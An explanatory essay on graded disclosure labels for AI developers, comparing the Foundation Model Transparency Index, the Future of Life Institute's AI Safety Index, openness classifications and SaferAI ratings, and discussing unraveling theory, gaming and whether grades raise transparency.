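# Graded disclosure labels as incentives for safety transparency among AI developers

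## What a graded disclosure label is and how it is meant to work

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored thirteen AI companies out of 100 for transparency, meaning how much a company tells outsiders about its models, the resources behind them, its tests and its policies. IBM scored highest, with 95. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, scored lowest, with 14 each. To score each company, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compared what it discloses with a list of criteria, called indicators. Some indicators cover the data and hardware used to build the company's main model, and others cover the tests it ran or the rules it sets for users.

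A graded disclosure label is a published score, letter, star or class that ranks a developer or model wholly or partly by how much it discloses. University researchers and nonprofit organisations issue most of the labels for AI, and no law obliges developers to answer their questions. Wan and colleagues hope that measuring companies will encourage them to disclose more, and other raters hope that being observed will also lead companies to behave more safely. Whether the labels have either effect is disputed.

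### Points, letters, classes, stars and tables

The December 2025 scores are a points index. The rater awards points for each indicator and adds them up, so a reader can see how far apart two companies are and break each total down by indicator.

A letter grade is coarser, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on the letter scale that American schools use. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* describes a similar method for the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. Inspectors subtract points from 100 for each violation and convert the result into an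 A, B or C.

Only ten of the institute's 37 indicators fall under "information sharing". The rest concern matters such as risk assessment and governance, so the definition above has to include grades that only partly rank disclosure. Disclosure also affects the other grades, because the experts work from public documents and from a survey that companies may decline to answer. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer could do well on it without publishing anything, so it is a safety rating rather than a disclosure label.

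The European Union's energy label sorts refrigerators and washing machines into ranked bands. Openness schemes for AI similarly sort models into ranked classes, based on which parts of a model the developer releases. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed prototype labels in the energy-label style to sixteen people who work with or study AI. The prototypes covered a model's efficiency and accuracy, but not safety. One interviewee said they felt like a shopper choosing a washing machine, and that this was useful "if what it says is true". Interviewees generally liked the labels' simplicity, but their trust depended heavily on the issuer's credibility.

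Star ratings condense information as much as letter grades do. The American road safety agency reduces engineering calculations and crash tests to a rating of one to five stars for a car's resistance to rolling over. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies that supplies much of the theory in this field, use the rollover stars to show that any rating sacrifices detail for simplicity and replaces the reader's judgement of what matters with the rater's. They insist that the underlying facts stay available to anyone who wants them, and they would not count a rating without those facts as transparency.

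The ungraded table is at the far end of the range. An example is the nutrition panel on packaged food in the United States, which lists fat, sugar and salt in a fixed format and lets shoppers judge for themselves. The closest equivalent in AI is the model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its properties, tests and limits. Model cards carry no grade, but they provide much of the information that raters use to assign grades.

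### Transparency, openness and safe practice

A good disclosure grade does not necessarily mean that a model is open or that its maker is careful, though readers easily take it as a sign of either.

A model's openness is how much of its code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) other people may obtain and reuse. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's summary, calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses a lot about its practices. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had open flagship models in 2025 but averaged only 30 points out of 100. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, had a closed flagship model but ranked in the top three for transparency. Developers of open models scored higher on average than the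 others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that advantage.

Models described as "open" vary in how much their developers disclose. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Critics call it open-washing when a developer describes a model as open but withholds the parts that would let others inspect or rebuild it.

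A company can disclose its safety practices well even when those practices are weak. In July 2026, the same Future of Life Institute panel gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Safety frameworks are published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The institute reported that five companies had released fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

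Conversely, a careful developer may disclose little. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a developer, since they would need the withheld information to do so. This is a serious limitation of any disclosure grade, because a low score is evidence of limited disclosure, which is compatible with both good and bad practice.

### From disclosure to response

Fung and colleagues studied "targeted transparency", their term for laws that compel companies or public bodies to publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices to achieve a stated public purpose. Examples include laws that require nutrition labels or reports of factories' toxic emissions. Grades for AI developers don't compel disclosure. This matters because Fung and colleagues count enforcement among the five features that every such policy needs, and think companies often volunteer too little information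 for the public to base decisions on. Their account is still the best available description of how published information is supposed to change a company's conduct.

They describe an "action cycle" in which companies publish information, users absorb it and choose differently, and the companies notice and change what they do. A graded label adds a rater in the middle, and it works only if six things happen: the rater collects information, the rater compresses it into a grade, an audience notices the grade, the audience rewards or punishes the developer, the developer responds, and the response is real.

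Raters struggle to collect information wherever they depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, but had to gather the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the total score reflects, to some degree, how much work a company is willing to do for the rater. Reported information can also be inaccurate. American factories that had to report toxic emissions could choose among estimating methods, and changing methods sometimes produced a sudden drop in reported emissions with no corresponding drop in actual emissions.

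Reducing information to a single grade works badly when the subject does not fit on one scale. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale to signal the danger of terrorism. Fung and colleagues argue that the scheme became a joke because the threats were too varied for one scale and people could not tell from a colour what to do. Readers may also misjudge what a number measures. Journalists treated pounds of chemicals released as a ranking of danger to health and used it to name the "worst" polluters, although a pound of one substance can be far more harmful than a pound of another. Treating a transparency total as a safety score is much the same mistake, since a developer can gain points for reporting its energy use while disclosing nothing about dangerous capabilities.

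Then someone has to see the grade when it can affect a choice. Fung and colleagues say that people use new information when it is valuable to them, fits the way they already decide and is easy to understand. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The safety sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals do badly, and in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. AI grades have no similar display at the point of choice. The public mostly sees them in the press, as in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, where Kulp (2025) reported in Fortune that few of the Future of Life Institute's grades rose above a C.

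People who notice a disclosure may be unable to act on it. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and a worker who learns that a solvent is dangerous may not be able to change jobs. Intermediaries can sometimes act where individuals cannot. American banks have had to publish figures on their mortgage lending since 1975, and in 1989 Congress strengthened the law so that the figures also covered applicants' race and income. Few home buyers looked up the figures, but community organisations and regulators used them to press banks over discrimination. Wan and colleagues hope that policymakers, journalists, business clients, consumers and investors will play a similar role.

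The developer has to notice the reaction, read it correctly and care about it. A cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales because shoppers read the label might blame a rival's advertising instead. Even when buyers' preferences are clear, car makers need three or four years to redesign a model. But companies sometimes act because they expect a reaction, before any arrives. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that some chemical firms began cutting toxic pollution once they knew they would have to report it, before the public and the press had reacted. Wan and colleagues suspect that the incentive is weaker in AI. The five companies in their index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, all finished in the middle, and the researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high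 one.

The last link is the hardest to check from outside. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. In their example, nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes behaviour without reducing heart disease. For AI developers, a label is effective only if new disclosures contain something an outsider can use and, if the label's purpose is safety, the practices behind those disclosures improve.

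Disclosure policies with the force of law have a mixed record. Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight such policies in the United States and judged corporate financial reporting, Los Angeles restaurant grades and mortgage disclosure highly effective. Nutrition labels, toxic emissions reporting and workplace chemical warnings were moderately effective, while hospital safety reports and advance notice of factory closures achieved little. In the successful cases, the information had become part of both users' and companies' routine decisions. These results give no reason to expect labels without legal force to do better. Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken over time than to improve.

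### Gaming and moving targets

Four terms describe what can happen between a rater and the people it rates.

**Gaming** means raising a grade without improving what the grade is meant to measure. For example, a teacher who drills pupils on last year's exam questions may raise the school's results while teaching the pupils very little.

**Box-ticking** is a mild form of gaming in which someone meets the wording of a criterion with information that helps nobody. For example, a landlord who must tell tenants where the fuse box is might write "in the building".

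**Raising the standard** means making a grade harder to earn from one edition to the next. It is the usual remedy when too many companies pass or the old criteria are out of date. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Wan and colleagues changed their indicators for 2025, so a company's score could fall even if it still disclosed everything it had before.

That remedy may create a **ratchet effect**, in which people hold back now because they expect good performance to bring a tougher target. For example, a salesperson who has met the year's quota by November, and knows the boss will base next year's quota on this year's sales, has a reason to leave some orders until January.

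### Three views and the questions that divide them

On one view, grades work because a public ranking makes AI companies' conduct visible and comparable, which counters the competitive pressure towards speed and profit. The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A nonprofit can grade companies across borders without waiting for a legislature.

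Sceptics reply that grades produce box-ticking. A developer that wants a better score will look for the easiest way to get one, which is usually to write a paragraph that satisfies the indicator but reveals nothing important. Sceptics consider this worse than wasted effort, because a rising score reassures people who cannot check what it is based on.

A third group holds that only legal duties work, and only if someone with access and the power to punish checks the answers. Fung and colleagues say that disclosure policies fail without enforcement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the Future of Life Institute's July findings as a sign that the industry's voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Stanford HAI considers the subjects on which companies have stayed silent through three editions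 of the index ripe for policy intervention.

These views can overlap. A person might think that grades are easy to game and still want them as a first draft of a law. Where they conflict, the disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Do developers disclose more because someone grades them, or would they have published the same things anyway?
2. Is the additional disclosure useful to outsiders, and does it go with safer practice? Believers in grades expect that it does. Those who fear box-ticking expect neither.
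3. Does anyone whose opinion matters to a developer, such as a large customer, an investor or a regulator, act on the grade?
4. Can a rater with no legal powers verify what companies say, and raise the standard faster than they learn to game it? Advocates of legal duties answer no, and would give the job to an inspector.

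## How the current AI labels are scored

At least half a dozen schemes grade AI developers, and a company can rank in the middle of one and at the bottom of another. DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, scored 32 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety. The raters used different evidence and combined it by different rules, so a grade means little to readers who don't know how it was calculated.

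### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and kept nine unchanged. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it watches for misuse.

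Some points take almost no effort to earn. One indicator is "Are the terms of use of the model disclosed?", and a link to the terms is enough. All thirteen companies earned that point. Another indicator covers whether the developer measures and discloses "the overlap between the training set and the dataset used to evaluate model capabilities". Overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions will score misleadingly well. The index team publishes a score sheet for every company, with notes on what earns each point. According to the notes in one of these sheets, the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a company must give an overlap figure for every capability test it reports and explain how it calculated the figure. This takes engineering work, and the result may embarrass the company. No company earned the point, which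 counts no more toward the total than the one for linking to the terms.

Eleven of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's dangers. Five cover risks and how the company tested for them, five cover the safeguards it added, and one covers the thresholds that would delay a release. A broader count of 26 would also include seven on monitoring after release, five on safeguards for products built on the model, and three on accountability, such as whistleblower protection. Even by that count, roughly three-quarters of the score concerns other subjects.

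A developer can earn many of these safety points by disclosing that it lacks the precaution in question. For example, it gets the whistleblower point if it describes its policy or states that it has none. The same rule applies to 19 of the 26 indicators, including those on outside testing, risk thresholds and oversight bodies, so a company could in principle earn 19 points by stating in writing that it takes none of these precautions. The rule makes sense for a measure of transparency, because it is useful for outsiders to know that a company has no whistleblower policy.

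### How the transparency team gathers and checks its evidence

Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on themselves on each indicator and gave them four weeks, with up to two more on request. Seven agreed. Of those that declined, one did not consider itself an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

The team graded six companies without the companies' help. For these, researchers searched company websites, model cards, papers and reports to regulators. They also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so the team reviewed everything it found.

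Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. This level of agreement suggests that the criteria are clear enough for different people to apply them the same way. The scorers compare what a company says with the wording of the indicator and cannot inspect its data centres or internal records, so their agreement does not show that the companies' statements are true.

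Next, each company received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Many sent long email replies or met the team by video. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators. The average score rose by nearly 10 points, to about 41, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most of the change came from the companies' responses, and a small part came from the team making its scoring more consistent. A company therefore has two good opportunities to improve its score, first by writing its own report and then by contesting the draft scores.

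### Grades for openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes instead of adding up points. It divides a complete release into 17 components of code, data and documentation, and specifies which ones a developer must publish for each class. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science adds the training data and a full research paper.

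Each class requires everything in the class below it, and a developer must release every required component to qualify. A company that withholds its training data therefore cannot reach the top class, whereas in a points index it could make up the lost points with good documentation elsewhere. The rule is harsh, but it makes the label easy to interpret, because every developer in a class has released at least the same components.

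Each component also needs a suitable licence. White and colleagues distinguish completeness, meaning which components are available, from openness, meaning whether the licences let people use, change and redistribute them freely. They count GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They call BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, only "source-available" because its licence imposes restrictions. About 65 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had no licence at all and so would fail. Developers can check a model with an accompanying tool, then release the missing component or change the licence.

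The European Open Source AI Index, maintained by academics and community members, allows for partial openness. The current version dates from 9 April 2026. Its method builds on work by Radboud University researchers Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), who assessed more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions of openness. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, an account of their study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a system gets one point for each dimension on which it is open, half a point if it is partly open and nothing if it is closed. For example, an API, the connection through which other software uses a model, is only partly open if users have to register.

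Entries in the European index give the evidence for each verdict. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the entry on training code notes "sparse source code and some examples" of one kind of training. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence, but a permissive licence on the weights does not satisfy the index's licence criterion, which also covers all data sources and the training code. The index is open to public contributions, so a developer that disagrees with an entry can supply better evidence.

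Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has a newer scheme with finer steps. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* defines six items, each worth zero to three points:

- access to the weights, and the licence on them
- access to the training data, and the licence on it
- disclosure of the training method, and release of the code.

Graders score the data items twice, once for the model's initial training and once for its later refinement, and average the results. They then add up the scores for the six items and convert the total, which can be at most 18, to a 100-point scale. Only a third of the points depend on whether people can obtain and use the model. The rest depend on what the developer reveals about how it made the model, so this openness grade is close to a transparency grade.

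Several models share the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, 89, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 has open weights, data and code, but loses two points because anyone who reuses its training data must credit the source. OpenAI's o3 is among the lowest-scoring models, with a 6. That corresponds to a single point, which the index gives to a closed model that people can use through an API but whose output is partly hidden.

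The graders use only information that the developer has made public. Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, when a developer updates a model, they count only disclosures about the new release, unless the developer states which parts have stayed the same. A developer can therefore lose points by failing to say what has not changed. Artificial Analysis does not treat a score of 100 as the ideal. When it introduced the index, it acknowledged that safety, competition and legal duties can all be reasons to withhold something (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

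### Letter grades from a panel

The letter grades in the *AI Safety Index* depend on expert judgement much more than the openness scores do. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

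Staff arranged this material under the index's 37 indicators, which fall into six domains. Ten indicators are on information sharing, nine on current harms, six on risk assessment, and four each on safety frameworks, existential safety and governance.

Each of the seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains that he or she knew well. The expert gave each company a single letter per domain, rather than a score for each indicator, and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Every domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall grade, whether it has four indicators or ten.

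This method lets an expert disregard a trivial disclosure, whereas a sum of points would count it. However, outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade, because the institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed on a C or split between an A and an F.

The letters also exaggerate some small differences. Anthropic received a C+ with an average of 2.66, just below the 2.7 that corresponds to a B- on the usual American scale. xAI failed with 0.65, and another 0.05 would have earned it a D-.

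Companies can improve their grade a little by answering the institute's survey, because doing so is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Their answers can also help in other domains, since the survey asks about matters on which companies publish little, such as whistleblower policies and outside testing. Other indicators don't require a company's cooperation. Four of the nine on current harms, for example, use safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. The final grade therefore combines what a company says, what it does and how its models perform on tests.

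The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Unlike Wan and colleagues, it also does not let companies contest a draft grade. To get a better grade, a company must answer the survey, publish more before the deadline or change its practices in ways visible in the evidence.

For the safety frameworks domain, the institute borrowed its indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. SaferAI publishes its own ranking of companies' safety frameworks, which it last updated in July 2026. Its scheme has four parts:

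- **Risk identification** concerns whether the company looks for dangers systematically, for example by having testers attack its models.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** concerns whether it turns general statements about acceptable risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards and continued monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who is responsible for each risk and who oversees them.

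SaferAI rates what companies have published about their risk management, so a company could improve its rating by rewriting its framework before changing its practices. Still, a framework with clear thresholds gives outsiders something specific to hold the company to later.

SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings, although the institute's panel did its own grading. Poor ratings from both organisations are weaker confirmation than they appear, because both used the same criteria and much of the same evidence.

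### Labels for a single property

Some labels grade one property of a model, and several of these measure behaviour, not disclosure. AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from poor to excellent by how often they give unsafe answers to hazardous prompts. The AI Energy Score gives models one to five stars for their energy efficiency on a set task, such as generating text.

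The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin has built a label for the training data summaries that European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The lab assesses each summary on 242 questions, scores each section separately, and combines the results into an overall score. Because the label grades only the summary, a developer could do well by describing its data clearly, even if it should never have used some of that data.

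### DeepSeek and Alibaba under different schemes

DeepSeek's grades differ mainly because each scheme attaches a different value to releasing a model's weights.

For the transparency index, Stanford CRFM graded R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 scored 32 points, with 11 for the resources behind the model, 14 for the model itself and seven for what happens after release. DeepSeek did well on technical facts. It had disclosed that it trained V3, the model from which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

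The score sheet shows that yes-or-no answers require a lot of judgement. The scorers gave DeepSeek a point for training time after combining figures from different papers to get 67 days. They gave no point for the amount of computation, although they noted that a reader could estimate it from published figures. DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, but it got no point for cost because the estimates covered only computing. It did get a point for future plans because it told users to look forward to "multimodal support", the ability to handle images and other media.

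DeepSeek earned only three of its points from the 26 safety indicators in the broader count. It earned them for listing the risks it considered, naming a training method it used to make the model less harmful, and reporting that it had joined a Chinese set of safety commitments. It had published no results from tests of R1's risks.

Artificial Analysis uses a later model, DeepSeek v3.2, as an example in its openness specification. It gives the model three points out of three for open weights, two for describing its methods and none for access to training data. If v3.2 has the MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for R1, it would get another three points. If DeepSeek has also released neither usable data nor training code, the total is 8 out of 18, or 44 on the 100-point scale. A point for naming freely available software frameworks would raise that to 50.

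R1 could not be placed above the lowest class in White and colleagues' classification system, because DeepSeek released code for running the model but not for training it.

The Future of Life Institute grades the company as a whole. DeepSeek averaged 0.47, with a D- for current harms, a D- for information sharing and an F in the other four domains. It did not answer the survey and had published no safety framework. Its open weights did not raise its score, since none of the 37 indicators rewards releasing them. Releasing them may even lower the score on one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly do that once people have the weights on their own computers.

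Open weights with a permissive licence earn six of the 18 points in the Artificial Analysis scheme. In the transparency index, releasing the weights earns one point directly, but the documents that usually accompany them can earn several more.

Stanford CRFM and the Future of Life Institute rank Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese developers of open-weight models, in opposite order. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives Alibaba 26 points and DeepSeek 32, while the Future of Life Institute gives Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F.

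Half of DeepSeek's six-point lead over Alibaba comes from information about computing, for which DeepSeek earned four of the nine points and Alibaba earned one. This information helps researchers understand how a company built its model, but it reveals little about whether the model is safe. The institute's experts gave Alibaba a C- for current harms, a category in which its models had done better on benchmarks than expected.

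They also gave Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F on safety frameworks, even though the institute reports that neither company has published one. The institute attributes both grades largely to Chinese regulation, so the difference between them is hard to explain from the published summary. A fixed scoring rule would have settled this kind of question.

Customers who want to study or modify a model would learn most from the openness grades. Customers who want to know whether the developer has prepared for serious accidents would learn more from the institute's grades for individual domains.

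### The main schemes side by side

The table covers the schemes that grade developers or models at least partly on what they disclose or release. It leaves out labels that cover only one property.

| Scheme | Evidence | Rule | Checking | Current coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies' own reports, or the team's search of what they have published | 100 indicators, one point each | Two scorers per indicator; companies can respond to draft scores | 13 companies, December 2025 |
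| Model Openness Framework | Released components and their licences | Three classes; a model needs every required component | Comparison of the release with the class requirements, with the help of a tool | Models that developers release publicly |
| European Open Source AI Index | Public code, data, documents and licences | 14 dimensions: open, partly open or closed | Academics and community members maintain the entries | Generative AI systems that claim to be open; version of April 2026 |
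| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | Developers' own public information | Six items worth up to three points each, scaled to 100 | Graders match each item to a defined level | Open and closed models, with scores from 6 to 89 |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents, news, benchmark results and a company survey | Experts' letters, averaged within and then across six domains | Expert judgement; no independent verification of company claims | Nine companies, July 2026 |
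| SaferAI ratings | Companies' published safety frameworks | Ranking based on four areas of risk management | SaferAI's own analysis | Companies with public frameworks; updated July 2026 |

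## The case that grades make developers disclose more

A company with good news has a reason to publish it even if no law requires it to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies with middling or poor news publish it too, because buyers take silence as a sign of something worse. This effect, called unraveling, is the most ambitious argument for voluntary disclosure because it requires no regulator, only buyers who notice which companies stay silent.

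The organisations that grade AI developers also count on more ordinary motives, such as embarrassment and convenience, which matter most where the conditions for unraveling don't hold.

### How silence unravels

Suppose buyers would value five AI developers at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 if they knew how carefully each tested its models. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it. Buyers know the five figures but not which developer has which.

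If all five developers stay silent, buyers can only assume each is average, at 50. The developers at 90 and 70 are worth more than that, so they disclose. Buyers then know that the silent developers are the bottom three, whose average is 30, so the developer at 50 gains by disclosing too. That leaves two silent developers with an average of 20, so the developer at 30 discloses. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

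But disclosure usually costs something. If it costs 15, a developer discloses only when its value minus 15 is more than the value buyers assume for developers that stay silent. The developer at 50 would keep 35, so it still discloses. The developer at 30 would keep only 15, less than the 20 it gets by staying silent alongside the developer at 10, so both stay silent. If disclosure costs 25, the developer at 50 stays silent too.

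| Still silent | What buyers assume about them | Who speaks if disclosure is free | Who speaks at a cost of 15 | Who speaks at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 | 90 and 70 | 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | (step skipped) | (step skipped) | 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | nobody |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | nobody | |
| 10 | 10 | nobody | | |

The outcome also depends on what buyers expect at the start. If they already believed that only the worst developer stays silent, silence would earn a developer just 10. With disclosure costing 15, the developer at 30 would then do better to disclose and keep 15. A rater can therefore be useful even if it discovers nothing new, because printing a zero beside a company's name shows buyers that the company is silent and suggests how to interpret the silence.

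The transparency index for AI gives no points for items a developer does not disclose. Refinitiv, which scores companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, used to give companies half of the maximum score for undisclosed data, according to *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024). A revision in 2020 removed the credit. Under the old rule, a company that would have scored less than half on an item was better off leaving it blank.

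### Where the conditions hold for AI developers

Unraveling requires claims that buyers can believe. Grossman and Milgrom assume that a company may withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. Claims about openness come closest to meeting this condition, because anyone can download a model's weights and read its licence. White and colleagues let developers classify their own models and rely on others to dispute undeserved classifications. Claims about the source of training data, or about who inside a company can stop a release, are much harder to check because no rater has the necessary access.

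Buyers must also pay attention. Suppose that disclosure is free, but half of the buyers draw no conclusion from silence and value any silent developer at 50. Once only the developers at 30 and 10 are silent, the attentive buyers value each at 20, and the average across all buyers is 35. The developer at 30 therefore stays silent. Some AI developers told the index team that they had taken part because customers asked about transparency, so these developers face attentive buyers.

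The low-cost condition fails most plainly, above all for training data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, point out that companies may be liable if their data contains copyrighted, private or illegal material. Publishing the data would help anyone who wanted to sue. In the index's first edition (2023), none of the ten companies earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data.

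Trade secrecy also discourages disclosure. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training or how its dataset was built. Stanford CRFM notes that companies often defend such omissions as protecting proprietary information or preventing misuse that would harm society.

Disclosure in 2024 roughly matched what the theory predicts. Developers earned 89 percent of the available points for describing their models' capabilities, but only 7 percent of those for giving outsiders access to data. Bommasani and colleagues explain the high scores partly by self-interest, because customers find a well-documented model easier to use and more appealing.

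Buyers also learn less from a developer's silence when disclosure is expensive or legally risky. If lawyers advise every developer to say nothing about its data, a buyer cannot tell which developer has the worst data. Silence is less revealing too when a developer may not have the information, because a buyer has no reason to think badly of a company for not publishing figures it never collected. Several developers told the index team that only the businesses deploying their models, or the users themselves, knew how people used the models.

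Advocates of grading can reply that developers exaggerate the obstacles. Of the 100 indicators in 2024, 96 were satisfied by at least one developer and 89 by more than one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that every developer could improve sharply by copying whichever rival discloses most on each subject. This argument is persuasive for subjects such as usage policies but weaker for copyright, where the only developer to score was the group behind StarCoder, a model for writing code. That group included BigCode, an open scientific collaboration, and a company that trained its model on disputed material cannot easily follow its example.

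Unraveling is therefore a reasonable explanation for why developers publish test results and documentation that help them sell. It gives little reason to expect them to disclose training data, because disclosure carries large risks and buyers can see innocent reasons for withholding it.

### Ranking last, and other pressures

Readers can see which company ranks last without knowing what counts as a good score. The Future of Life Institute uses such comparisons in its key findings for July 2026, which describe Mistral as "dead last" on safety and report that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company that could ignore a D might still dislike ranking below its competitors in a table that journalists will reprint.

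Stanford CRFM also hopes that developers less transparent than their peers will face public pressure. If the leading companies care only about avoiding a very low rank, as Wan and colleagues suspect, this pressure will increase disclosure more among low-ranked developers than among high-ranked ones.

A ranking may also make developers less afraid to disclose first. A developer that publishes more than its rivals about its model's risks could lose investors or attract regulators' attention simply because its faults are easier to see. Stanford CRFM raises this problem when arguing for legal requirements, which would bind every developer. A rater can offer only part of that protection because it cannot make rivals answer, but it asks every developer the same questions and publishes the answers together, so no company has to disclose before the others.

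Pressure also comes from inside the company. Stanford CRFM believes that some developers don't disclose information because nobody there has considered whether to, rather than because they have something to protect. It expects ethics and safety teams to have an outsized influence in these cases. A team member who wants the company to report its energy use can use the index to show managers an indicator for it, a written argument for disclosing it, and a list of competitors that already do, instead of preparing the whole case alone.

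The index also reduces the work of disclosing. In a large company, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives may all have to approve a statement before it goes out, and Bommasani and colleagues list this coordination among the reasons companies don't disclose. A fixed list of questions lets a company agree on its answers once and reuse them. In the example of the five developers, reducing the cost of disclosing from 25 to 15 is enough to get the developer at 50 to disclose.

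White and colleagues do the most to make disclosure convenient. The free tool that goes with their framework recommends licences and supplies a badge for the project's web page. The badge is meant to show the public that the developer is committed to openness, and the framework's ranked classes are meant to encourage developers to release more each time.

Letting developers apply for the badge themselves is convenient, but it also lets a developer that releases very little ignore the scheme. White and colleagues accept that some developers will be reluctant to share their work, and they urge the AI community to "recognize and reward" those that share it. Until someone provides that recognition and reward, the badge gives developers little reason to disclose more.

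In place of a template, the Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of recommendations, which it presents as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some fit that description. For example, DeepSeek could publish a whistleblower policy without redesigning anything. Others would take much more. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause development, and wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's own safety advisers. A company that has already decided against these measures is unlikely to adopt them for a better grade.

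Finally, a rater can obtain information just by asking for it. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, Bommasani and colleagues found that developers had apparently withheld information in many cases because they misunderstood an indicator. Direct contact could clear up these misunderstandings. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. Newly disclosed information accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

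Some of the developers' answers earned no points. AI21 Labs described the kinds of people who write most of the internet's text, but this description did not meet the standard for the indicator on data creators. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, explained that it could not share its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. A company interested only in points would have had little reason to write either answer, so contact with a rater can lead developers to disclose more than the scoring rules require.

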